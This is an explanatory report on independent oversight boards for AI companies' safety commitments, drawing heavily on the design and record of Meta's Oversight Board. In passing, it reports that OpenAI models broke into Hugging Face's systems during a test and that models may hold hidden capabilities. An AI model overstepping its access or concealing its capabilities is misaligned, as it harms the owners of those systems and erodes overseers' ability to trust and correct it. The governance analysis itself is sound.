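# Independent oversight boards for AI safety commitments

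## What is an independent oversight board, and what could it review at an AI company?

An independent oversight board is an outside body that a company sets up to review whether the company follows its published policies and to publish the findings. Its powers come from contracts and a charter rather than from statute. The charter is the founding document that sets out which decisions the board may review, what it may do about them and who sits on it. The largest working example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content moderation on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Since late 2025, some of its members and others have proposed similar boards for AI companies. These boards would review safety commitments, which are a company's public promises about how it will test its models, secure them against theft, and release or withhold them.

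### Four bodies that resemble an oversight board

A committee of the company's directors also supervises management and can usually see more than any outsider. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to its Safety and Security Committee. But directors belong to the company they supervise, answer for its business as well as its safety, and can generally keep their conclusions private.

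An advisory ethics council is made up of outsiders, but the company chooses which questions to ask them and may ignore their advice. Unless a charter fixes the council's jurisdiction (the decisions and policies it may review), its members have no right to take up a matter the company would rather not discuss.

When an AI company hires an auditor for a particular job, it picks the firm, agrees the scope and pays the fee, and the public may hear nothing about the result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that could do this work, from the Big Four accounting firms to law firms and specialist evaluators such as METR. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make their reviews too favourable. An oversight board could hire auditors to do its checking, but it would publish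 its own conclusions.

A government regulator has powers that the company never agreed to and cannot withdraw, while an oversight board can impose fines only if the company agrees to it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, which a board would also read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

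### What AI companies publish

The main document a board could review is the safety framework, in which an AI company sets out its commitments on severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to thresholds within them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that this called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as The Next Web had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A board would often be reviewing conduct under a framework that the company was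 about to replace.

Companies also make pledges to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists several sets, including eight commitments to the White House and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The White House commitments, which fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024, fill three pages and contain promises as broad as "protecting children". Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

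A third kind of document describes how models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the text around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new version in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. A board could test this by running many such conversations, but it would have trouble calling a failure a breach. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. A board could more easily review a promise about the document, such as a promise to test models against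 it or to record changes to it.

Safety frameworks also mix promises with recommendations and goals. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic declines to follow unilaterally. It also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Before reviewing a framework, a board would have to identify which parts are promises.

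### One commitment in detail

One of the policy's firmer commitments is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A Risk Report is Anthropic's own account of the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place and its reasons for continuing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, divides the case on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) into eight claims. It lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

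To keep the promise, Anthropic must do more than meet a deadline. Its staff must assess each threat, draft the report, and collect internal criticism. They must then send the draft and the criticism for approval to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. An outsider can check some of this using the policy and the relevant dates.

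The list of models is harder to check. A report has to cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes internal models running large-scale, fully autonomous research. To check that nothing is missing, a reviewer would need a record of internal deployments and what staff used each model for. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses such an increased risk. Because the 30 days start with the company's own determination, a reviewer would want to know the date of that decision and whether staff had the evidence weeks earlier.

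When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to either keeping its practice in line with the description or tracking and reporting noteworthy departures. Each new report therefore adds to what a board could review.

### Compliance review and adequacy review

Checking whether Anthropic did all this would be a compliance review, which assesses whether a company did what its own policy requires. An adequacy review assesses whether the policy, if followed, is good enough to control the risk. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, and they also include how a company implements its framework in adequacy.

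A company can comply fully with its safety policy and still fall short on adequacy. Suppose that Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on time, covers every model it should, and concludes that AI systems across the industry, including its own, impose a high risk of catastrophe. It goes ahead anyway, arguing that its models add little to the danger that rival models would create regardless. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows this with explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body at Anthropic, and some further analysis of competitors and benefits. If Anthropic obtains the approvals and publishes the analysis, it passes a compliance review. But an adequacy reviewer who asks whether the policy has kept the risk low would have to conclude from the company's own evidence that it has not.

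Anthropic replies that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Whether the policy is adequate therefore depends on whether the reviewer measures total risk or only the risk Anthropic adds. The same dispute would arise at OpenAI, which has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would do this only if overall risk does not increase.

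Breaches can also be nearly harmless. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and listed a few instances in which it had missed the letter of the requirements. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. That may have been sensible, since the company said rushing made testing worse, but Anthropic had found the breach, judged its gravity and changed the rule without an outside ruling on any of these steps.

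Compliance is easier for a board to review, because the company wrote the standard and can hardly object to it. But a company can improve its compliance record by promising less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These criteria may be too demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies had written down rather than what they did. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the demanding criteria do not fully explain the low scores. They found phrases like "may consider" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. A reviewer could not easily show that a company had broken a commitment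 worded that way.

### Why outside review is on the agenda

Almost nobody except the people who carry out a safety framework knows whether the company is following it. Homewood and colleagues say that customers, governments and rival developers lack this information, as do senior managers, directors and employees on other projects. They think outside reviews would improve compliance, partly because research suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Rivals' lack of information also matters because a company that believes its competitors are cutting corners has a reason to do the same.

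What the companies publish has narrowed the gap but not closed it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". One Roadmap goal was to build an in-house method for finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters, and the method had to match or beat all the participants in the company's public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declared the goal complete as of 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, based on the company's own comparison. The claim may well be right, but Anthropic set the goal, designed the test and judged the result.

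Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that in the meantime independent bodies might do so through voluntary mechanisms. The strongest objection is that a bad review could be worse than none, because a reviewer who wrongly clears a company gives the public and the company's own directors a false sense of security.

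### What outsiders could establish about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues attempted something close to a compliance review from outside the companies. They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each of the 16 companies, they gathered documents the company itself had released by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

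OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their tables.

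The meaning of the result is much less clear. A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish any, except under the pledge on public reporting. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, for good security reasons. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something for every indicator on weight security. The scoring could also overstate companies' performance. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, in part because companies that made no such models received credit automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 83.9%.

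The study therefore cannot distinguish a broken promise from one that the company kept but did not document. A board with an information right, which is a contractual right to access documents, systems or people, could often tell the difference. Access would still not settle what a vague commitment such as "protecting children" requires.

### Five questions for comparing oversight bodies

An outside body can be called independent and still differ from another in almost every respect that matters. Five questions bring out the differences.

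1. Who appoints it? Anthropic selects the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but since April 2026, as Anthropic records, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the selection.

2. Who pays it? In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* Anthropic rules out, as an example of a poor choice, reviewers who could not survive without continued work from Anthropic and companies like it. A board living on one company's money might not pass that test.

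3. What standard does it apply? It could apply the company's policy, a law or its own view of what is safe. Anthropic has chosen narrowly for the third-party review that it promises to commission about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Where the standard is the company's policy, the reviewer also has to know which version applied: Anthropic issued nine between September 2023 and July 2026.

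4. What may it see? The answer could be published documents only, unredacted reports, or internal records and the staff who wrote them.

5. What binds the company? Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, explaining the 2026 rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that readers had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" with a promise to pause development under some conditions. Anthropic had in fact always been able to revise the policy. The directors can still amend it, after consulting the Trust, so long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

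## Where does Meta's Oversight Board get its powers, and how does it decide a case?

Meta has answered most of these questions for its Oversight Board in public legal documents. The company cannot dismiss a board member or rewrite the charter by itself. But it chooses the trustees who manage the board's money, and it has promised to follow the board's decisions only on individual pieces of content.

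### Origins

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, took up the idea in 2018 amid public criticism. That March, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and United Nations investigators blamed the platform for helping to spread hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, proposed that the company create a kind of court for its decisions about speech. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the plan that November and compared the new body to a supreme court.

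Facebook already had an elaborate system of rules for the board to apply. *The Facebook Oversight Board* (Klonick, 2020) describes the company's Community Standards as semipublic rules that had come to work like a body of law for more than two billion users. Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the board's creation, took no money from Facebook and did the research without a nondisclosure agreement. *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (Klonick, 2021) describes a May 2019 meeting in the basement of a New York hotel, where 43 lawyers, academics and media experts consulted by Facebook signed nondisclosure agreements before discussing the board.

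Facebook published the charter in September 2019. In a letter about it, Zuckerberg compared the Oversight Board to Facebook's board of directors, saying it would make the company answer to users as directors make it answer to shareholders (Facebook, 2019). The comparison is loose because shareholders elect directors, whereas users don't elect the Oversight Board's members. In Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs, said he hoped the charter would lead to a model for the whole industry.

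Facebook named 20 members to the Oversight Board in May 2020. The board began taking cases that October and issued its first five rulings on 28 January 2021, overturning Facebook's decision in four.

### A trust that owns a company

Facebook put two legal bodies, a trust and a company, between itself and the board's members. It gave money to the trust, which owns the company, and the company signs contracts with the members and employs their staff. Therefore, no member works for Meta or is paid directly by it.

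In most trusts, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people. Facebook chose a form of Delaware trust in which they hold it for a purpose instead. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) gives the board's independent judgment as the reason for having a trust. According to Business Law Today (2019), Delaware law is attractive because it lets such a trust continue indefinitely and lets its founder divide duties among several trustees.

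The Oversight Board's current trust agreement (2025) uses that second freedom. A corporate trustee, originally a subsidiary of the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, holds and invests the money. Three to six individual trustees decide how to use it. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot dissolve it and take the money back. However, the trustees need Meta's consent to set an investment plan, form another company, move the trust out of Delaware or transfer its assets to another trust.

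The trust agreement defines the trust's purpose as supporting independent decisions and advice on "content governance on one or more online platforms". Another social media company could pay into the trust and would then make the same commitment as Meta to follow the board's decisions. An AI company's promises about testing or securing its models would not obviously count as content governance, so the trustees and Meta would probably have to amend the agreement before the trust could support a board to oversee those promises.

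The trust owns Oversight Board LLC, whose managers approve the board's budget and formally appoint its members. All the individual trustees automatically serve as managers, and the board's current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) add its three to five co-chairs. The company's agreement with the trust, as published by the Oversight Board (2023), forbids the individual managers to interfere with which cases the board selects or how it decides them.

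### How people join and leave

Meta appoints the individual trustees and picks their chair. Under the trust agreement, a trustee's first term lasts two years and each later term lasts three. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, with or without cause, during the last six months of any term and the opening months of each later term. An amendment of 22 December 2025 seems to have lengthened that opening window from six months to twelve. The published text reads "sixtwelve (612) months", which appears to be the old and new numbers run together. If twelve is right, Meta can direct a trustee to resign without cause during 18 of the 36 months of a later term, up from 12.

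Outside those windows, Meta can remove a trustee only after someone has filed a complaint of serious misconduct with law enforcement, or after the trustee has been indicted or convicted. The other trustees can remove a colleague by majority vote at any time.

A trustee who wants to be reappointed has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta. Meta has shown little sign so far of using the power. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* now lists as trustees the same six people who signed the company's agreement in August 2023. They include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. The chair, Stephen Neal, is a lawyer who also sits on the board of the chipmaker Nvidia.

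Board members have more protection than trustees. Meta shaped the first group. It planned to select the co-chairs and then choose the other candidates jointly with them, according to its account of the public consultation (Facebook, 2019). Meta can now only propose candidates, as any member of the public can. A committee of the board interviews candidates, the whole board votes, and the individual managers then have 30 days to appoint or reject each one.

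The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, who can each serve up to three three-year terms. Members can be removed early only for breaching the code of conduct, and the charter expressly rules out removal over a content decision. Their pay cannot depend on how they vote. The bylaws let the board recommend a removal by a two-thirds vote, but they also let the individual managers act on their own initiative with the trustees' consent. Since the individual managers and the individual trustees are the same people, requiring that consent adds little.

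### Who can change the rules

Under the bylaws, if the board's legal documents conflict, the trust agreement takes priority, followed by the company's agreement, the charter and then the bylaws themselves. Each document has its own amendment procedure.

| Text | Who can amend it | Who else must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | The individual trustees | Meta |
| Charter | A majority of the individual trustees | Meta and a majority of the board |
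| Bylaws on the board and its procedure | Two-thirds of the board | The individual managers, plus Meta for the rules on reviewing cases |
| Bylaws on Meta's duties | Meta, after consulting the board and the individual managers | The individual managers, plus two-thirds of the board if the change removes one of its powers |
| Bylaws on user appeals | Meta, after consulting the board and the individual managers | The individual managers |
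| Bylaws on the trust and the company | The individual managers | Meta and the corporate trustee |

Some changes also need the consent of any trustee or manager whose duties they would increase.

Meta, the board and the trustees can each block a new charter. This is much stronger protection than Anthropic's safety policy has, since the company's directors can amend that policy after only consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Protection is weaker for the bylaws on user appeals, because Meta can narrow the right of appeal with only the managers' agreement. The bylaws forbid withholding consent unreasonably, so the managers would need a good reason to refuse.

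### What Meta promised and what it left out

Under the charter, the board's resolution of each case is binding, and Meta will carry it out promptly unless doing so could violate the law. The trust agreement makes a weaker promise, in which Meta and any other contributor "commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual content. If the two documents conflict, the trust agreement takes priority. Meta would find it hard to rely on the weaker wording in public because it has called the decisions binding for years, but a board for AI companies would do better to use the same wording in every document.

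Meta also promises to fund the trust, to give the board information it reasonably requires, and to respond publicly to its recommendations. It made these promises to the other parties in the structure. Under the trust agreement, Meta has obligations to the trustees, and the charter refers to a further contract under which the company supplies the board's services to Meta. Users can bring cases to the board, but the charter names no court or other body they could turn to if Meta ignored a ruling in their favour.

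The board's jurisdiction is narrow. The charter empowers it to make Meta allow or remove content, to uphold or reverse a label such as the one for graphic violence, and to interpret Meta's content policies. It has no powers that the charter does not list. The bylaws then exclude several kinds of content and decision:

- posts in Facebook's marketplace, dating service and fundraisers, as well as messages and spam
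- everything on WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct and Oculus, Meta's virtual reality service
- decisions about intellectual property and decisions that Meta made to meet a legal obligation
- cases in which a ruling to allow unlawful content could expose Meta, its employees or the board to criminal liability or action by a government.

Meta decides whether a case falls under the legal exclusions, though it must give the board its reasons. Under the June 2025 bylaws, users also cannot yet bring appeals about whole groups, pages and profiles. The board cannot issue binding rulings on the design of the feed, which determines how many people see a post.

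Before the board had heard any cases, Douek (2019) predicted another limit in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"*. The board would hear too small a share of Facebook's moderation decisions to give ordinary users due process. Its later practice fits her prediction, since it chooses a few cases that raise wider questions and bases recommendations on them. Volume would be less of a problem for an AI board, because an AI company publishes only a handful of major safety reports a year, whereas Meta removes millions of posts.

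### From appeal to decision

A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta has 15 days to take the dispute to the board. The user can be the person who posted the content or someone who reported it, and must have an active Facebook or Instagram account. The bylaws let the user explain in writing why Meta was wrong and how the decision could affect others.

Meta can also refer cases to the board. It promises to refer cases that are both significant (the effects are severe, widespread or important for public debate) and difficult (there are strong arguments on both sides). The board can turn a referral down.

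Staff sort the submissions, and a case selection committee chooses cases by majority vote, though the full board can overrule it. The current bylaws require the committee to have at least three members, whereas the Oversight Board's *OB Rulebook* (2024) describes a committee of at least five that rotates every three months. The committee has 90 days from the appeal or referral to choose. Under the charter, the board should look for cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies.

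Meta cannot end a case by reversing its decision. One of the board's first five cases was an appeal from a Brazilian woman whose Instagram photographs showed symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system had removed the post because it failed to recognize the Portuguese text about raising awareness. Facebook restored the post and asked the board to drop the case, but the board went ahead, ruled the removal improper and recommended that Facebook tell users when an automated system has removed their content. When Meta admits a mistake and reverses itself, the board can now also issue a summary decision, which a panel approves without a vote of the full board.

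A panel of five members hears a standard case. Staff assign members at random, subject to availability, and at least one comes from the region the content mainly affects. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* describes the original arrangement as four randomly chosen members and one from the region. The board keeps panelists' names secret for their safety.

The panel receives the user's statement, the history of the case and Meta's explanation of its decision. Under the bylaws, it can ask Meta further questions, for example about how far a post spread or how the company treated similar posts. Meta can decline to answer on several grounds, including privacy and legal privilege. Panels can also ask academics, linguists and public interest groups for advice, and the board invites comments from anyone. More than 9,000 people and organisations commented on the suspension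 of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021.

The panel then deliberates in private, and every panel member must vote. The panel tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by majority. Its draft decision sets out any dissent and goes to the whole board for comment. A majority of the board's members can send the case to a new panel. If a decision could reveal personal information, Meta's lawyers have about three days to check it for privacy, but they may not change its substance.

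The board aims to publish a standard decision within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case. Selection can take another 90 days, so a user could wait about six months even if everyone kept to the timetable. For urgent matters, Meta can ask for an expedited review, and the co-chairs decide whether to accept. The board designed this procedure to take between 48 hours and 30 days. An expedited decision is as binding as a standard one, but only the panel votes on it. The co-chairs can also expedite a case they selected without a referral, but only if Meta consents.

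Once the board publishes its decision, Meta has seven days to restore or remove the content. It must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and treat them the same way if it judges this technically and operationally feasible. Facebook (2020) promised the same seven-day deadline when it presented the first bylaws. The deadline for answering recommendations has grown from 30 days in the board's early period, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*, to 60 days in the current bylaws.

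### Meta's rules and human rights law

The panel first asks whether Meta applied its own rules and values correctly, and then whether the outcome is consistent with international human rights law. The charter provides only a modest basis for the second question. It tells members to pay particular attention to the effect of *removing* content, in light of human rights norms that protect free expression. In practice, the board has also applied those norms to content that Meta left up. The Oversight Board's website (2024) describes the task as checking Meta's decisions against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments.

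Human rights treaties bind governments rather than private companies. In 2021, however, Meta adopted a corporate policy that accepts the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to respect the rights in the main treaties. The board can therefore hold Meta to an outside standard that the company has accepted.

The most important text for the Board's work is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression that meet three conditions. The first is legality, which means the rule must be public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The second is a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others or public order. The third is necessity, which includes proportionality. The restriction must be needed to achieve the aim and must limit expression no more than the aim requires.

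Another of the first five cases shows how the test of legality works. A Facebook user posted a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, meaning it as a comment on Trump. Facebook removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals. The board accepted the user's reading, so Facebook had misapplied its rule. The rule was also defective because Facebook hadn't told users that anyone quoting such a person was expected to make clear that they were not expressing support. The board recommended that Facebook tell them.

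The first question is a compliance review in the sense used for AI companies. The second is closer to an adequacy review, but it measures the rule against a right. A board assessing whether a safety framework controls a risk would need technical evidence as well. It would also have no text with the standing of Article 19, which governments negotiated long before Facebook existed and which courts and UN bodies have interpreted for decades.

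### The Cambodian prime minister's video

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a speech live on his official Facebook page. He told people who accused his party of stealing votes in the 2022 local elections to choose between the legal system and a bat, and he threatened to gather party supporters to beat them up. The recording stayed on his page and was viewed about 600,000 times.

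Several users reported it. Meta's reviewers at first found no violation, but its policy specialists then concluded that the speech broke the rule against threats and incitement to violence. They left it up anyway under the newsworthiness allowance, an exception for content whose value to the public outweighs the risk of harm. One of the users appealed to the board, and Meta also referred the case.

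The board published its decision on 29 June 2023. It agreed with Meta's specialists that Hun Sen had broken the rule by clearly stating an intention to use violence. But it disagreed with Meta's decision to make an exception, because the harm from letting him spread threats through Facebook outweighed the public's interest in knowing what their prime minister said. The board gave weight to his reach online and his record of intimidating opponents. Meta had treated his power mainly as a reason to keep the speech available, but the board thought it also made the threats more credible.

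The board's human rights analysis led to the same result. Removing the video restricted a politician's speech, which normally deserves strong protection, but it helped protect the safety and political rights of the people he had threatened. The board considered removal necessary and proportionate because of who he was and what he could order others to do.

The board issued a binding order for Meta to remove the video. It also recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for six months, but it could not require this because its binding power covered the video in the case and not a new penalty on the account. The board may well have thought the suspension more important, because an official with millions of followers can make another threat in a new post.

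In the Trump case of 2021, by contrast, Facebook itself referred the suspension of Trump's accounts to the board, so the board could rule on it. The board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, and gave Facebook six months to reconsider the penalty. Facebook changed it to a two-year suspension. What a board can order therefore depends partly on which decision the company or the user brings to it.

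Meta removed Hun Sen's video on the day of the decision, more than five months after the speech and less than four weeks before a national election. Hun Sen had announced that he was leaving Facebook for the messaging service Telegram, and his page went offline, but he returned within weeks. His government barred the board's members from entering Cambodia.

At the end of August, Meta rejected the recommendation to suspend the accounts. It argued that a suspension outside its normal system of penalties would be inconsistent with its policies, including its protocol for public figures during civil unrest. The board had also asked Meta to make clear that this protocol covers countries where citizens live under a continuing threat of violence from their government.

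## Has the board changed what Meta does?

According to members of the board, Meta has carried out every binding ruling. It has also rewritten some of its rules on the board's advice. How much of the advice Meta has followed depends on what counts as following it. The board most often quotes a figure of about 75%, which includes changes that Meta has not finished and practices that Meta says it already had.

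### What the 75% includes

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who both sit on the board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They say Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part", which they note is the board's own count. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025. Meta has to respond to every recommendation, so that figure doesn't show how many it accepted.

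The board used to describe its percentage more carefully. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) classed 74% of 317 recommendations as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". Four months later, the board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, said simply that Meta "has implemented 75%".

The annual report also breaks the recommendations down by grade, as of 18 August 2025. *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the board's own tracking work, gives the shares for December 2023.

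| The board's grade | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 17% | 19% (60) |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 10% | 15% (47) |
| Meta reports progress | 33% | 28% (89) |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, but has published no proof | 19% | 15% (47) |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 5% | 4% (12) |
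| Meta declined, ignored or reframed the recommendation | 15% | 19% (60) |
| Meta has not yet responded | 1% | none listed |

In August 2025, then, the board could confirm that Meta had fully or partly carried out 107 of the 315 recommendations in the table, or 34%. To get anywhere near 74%, one has to add the next two rows. (The four rows together come to 77%, so the board may have calculated its headline figure on a different date.)

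The lower figure probably understates the board's eventual effect, because some changes take years. In January 2021, the board first asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had not done so by the end of 2023, but the board listed the change as made in its August 2025 report. Of the recommendations that Meta had finished dealing with, the board had verified 47%, up from 41% in December 2023.

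### How the board grades implementation

In its first year, the board noted whether Meta said it would follow a recommendation. It had no way to check whether Meta had done so, or whether Meta had understood the request. In 2021, for instance, the board asked for a report on how Facebook had enforced all its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Facebook replied that it would look for ways to communicate how well it was fighting misinformation about COVID-19, which was a different subject. The two sides cleared up the misunderstanding in conversation.

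In July 2021 the board set up an Implementation Committee of its own members and hired a team of data analysts to support it. The board now tries to ask for one change per recommendation and to state in advance what evidence would show that Meta had made it.

The board first grades Meta's reply to each recommendation. According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a "comprehensive" reply addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timeline and commits to action. A reply that does two of the three is "somewhat comprehensive". Shiffman and colleagues found that 53% of Meta's first replies fell into that middle category because they had no timeline.

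The Oversight Board can grade Meta's reply to a recommendation as comprehensive even when Meta declines the recommendation. After the case about the Goebbels quotation, the board asked Meta to publish a list of the people and organisations it considers dangerous, or at least some examples. Meta took no further action. A table published by the board records that Meta declined the recommendation after a feasibility assessment, and separately grades the reply as comprehensive.

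The grades in the table above come from a second check, which assesses implementation. Meta gets full marks only if it has published information that lets the board confirm the change. It must have carried out a central part of the recommendation and supplied enough data to prove it to get a partial grade, though it may have missed something important.

Meta uses its own labels, which are looser in places. In 2021 its "implementing fully" label covered recommendations that it had implemented or promised to implement. One current label, "no further updates", covers both recommendations that Meta refuses and those it considers already met, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, so that label alone can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term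 and 2 as having no further updates.

The board sometimes rates Meta's compliance more generously than Meta does. After the Goebbels case, it asked Meta for guidance on how users can make their intent clear when they discuss dangerous people. Meta said it had partly implemented this recommendation, while the board gave Meta's response the top grade.

The board calls its checks independent and awards the grades without Meta's approval, but most of the evidence comes from Meta. Changes to written rules are much easier to prove than better enforcement, because anyone can read the new text. To show that moderators and automated systems apply a rule better, Meta has to release internal data, and it often hesitates for reasons of privacy or security. The verified total therefore leans towards changes to written rules. Just over half of the recommendations that the board had verified by December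 2023 concerned the wording of policies. Only 29% concerned enforcement, compared with 47% of those still in progress.

### Three changes with data behind them

Board members most readily cite their recommendation on AI-generated content. In a case about an altered video of President Biden, the board recommended that Meta label manipulated media instead of relying on removal. Meta began labelling AI-created and altered content in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on 6 million of the Facebook items (about 2%) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 4%).

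These figures are Meta's estimates. They show that the labels are used on a very large scale, but not what share of deceptive videos got a label or whether people who saw one were less likely to be fooled.

Meta also changed how it treats people who break a rule for the first time. Users get strikes for violations, which can lead to account restrictions. In its first policy advisory opinion (advice on a whole policy rather than one post), the board urged Meta to consider gentler alternatives. Since early 2025, users who commit a less serious first offence can avoid the strike by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people started it in the first three months, and more than 80% finished. Meta would have to release data on repeat offences to show whether they also learned the rule.

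The third example is Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the writer was praising them. The word led to more removals than any other. In 2024 the board advised Meta to allow it unless the post contained signs of violence or praised the person in some other way, and Meta adopted most of this advice.

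In this case the board's own analysts measured the effect, using a research tool that Meta provides. Among posts with over 50,000 views, they found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. That is better evidence than a count supplied by Meta, but it only compares before and after, and events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

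The board has tried the same approach when Meta offered no evidence. In a case from Iran, it told Meta to allow a protest slogan that literally wishes death on the Supreme Leader but is used by protesters to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta said it had complied but gave no figures. According to Shiffman and colleagues, the board then counted posts through CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public content. The board found nearly 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram and no statistically significant change on Facebook. Its five-year review mentions only the Instagram result.

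Most recommendations have no such data. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* lists assessments for just 12 cases, and Meta based most of them on internal figures. Even these assessments can be hard to interpret. After the case of the Brazilian woman's breast cancer photographs, Meta improved its automated detection. It reported that, over 30 days in 2023, 2,500 items went to human reviewers instead of being deleted automatically because of the improvement. The board asked how many posts about breast cancer Meta removed in total, so that it could tell whether 2,500 was a large share. Meta did not provide the number. It also could not count the posts spared since 2021, because it had not kept the data.

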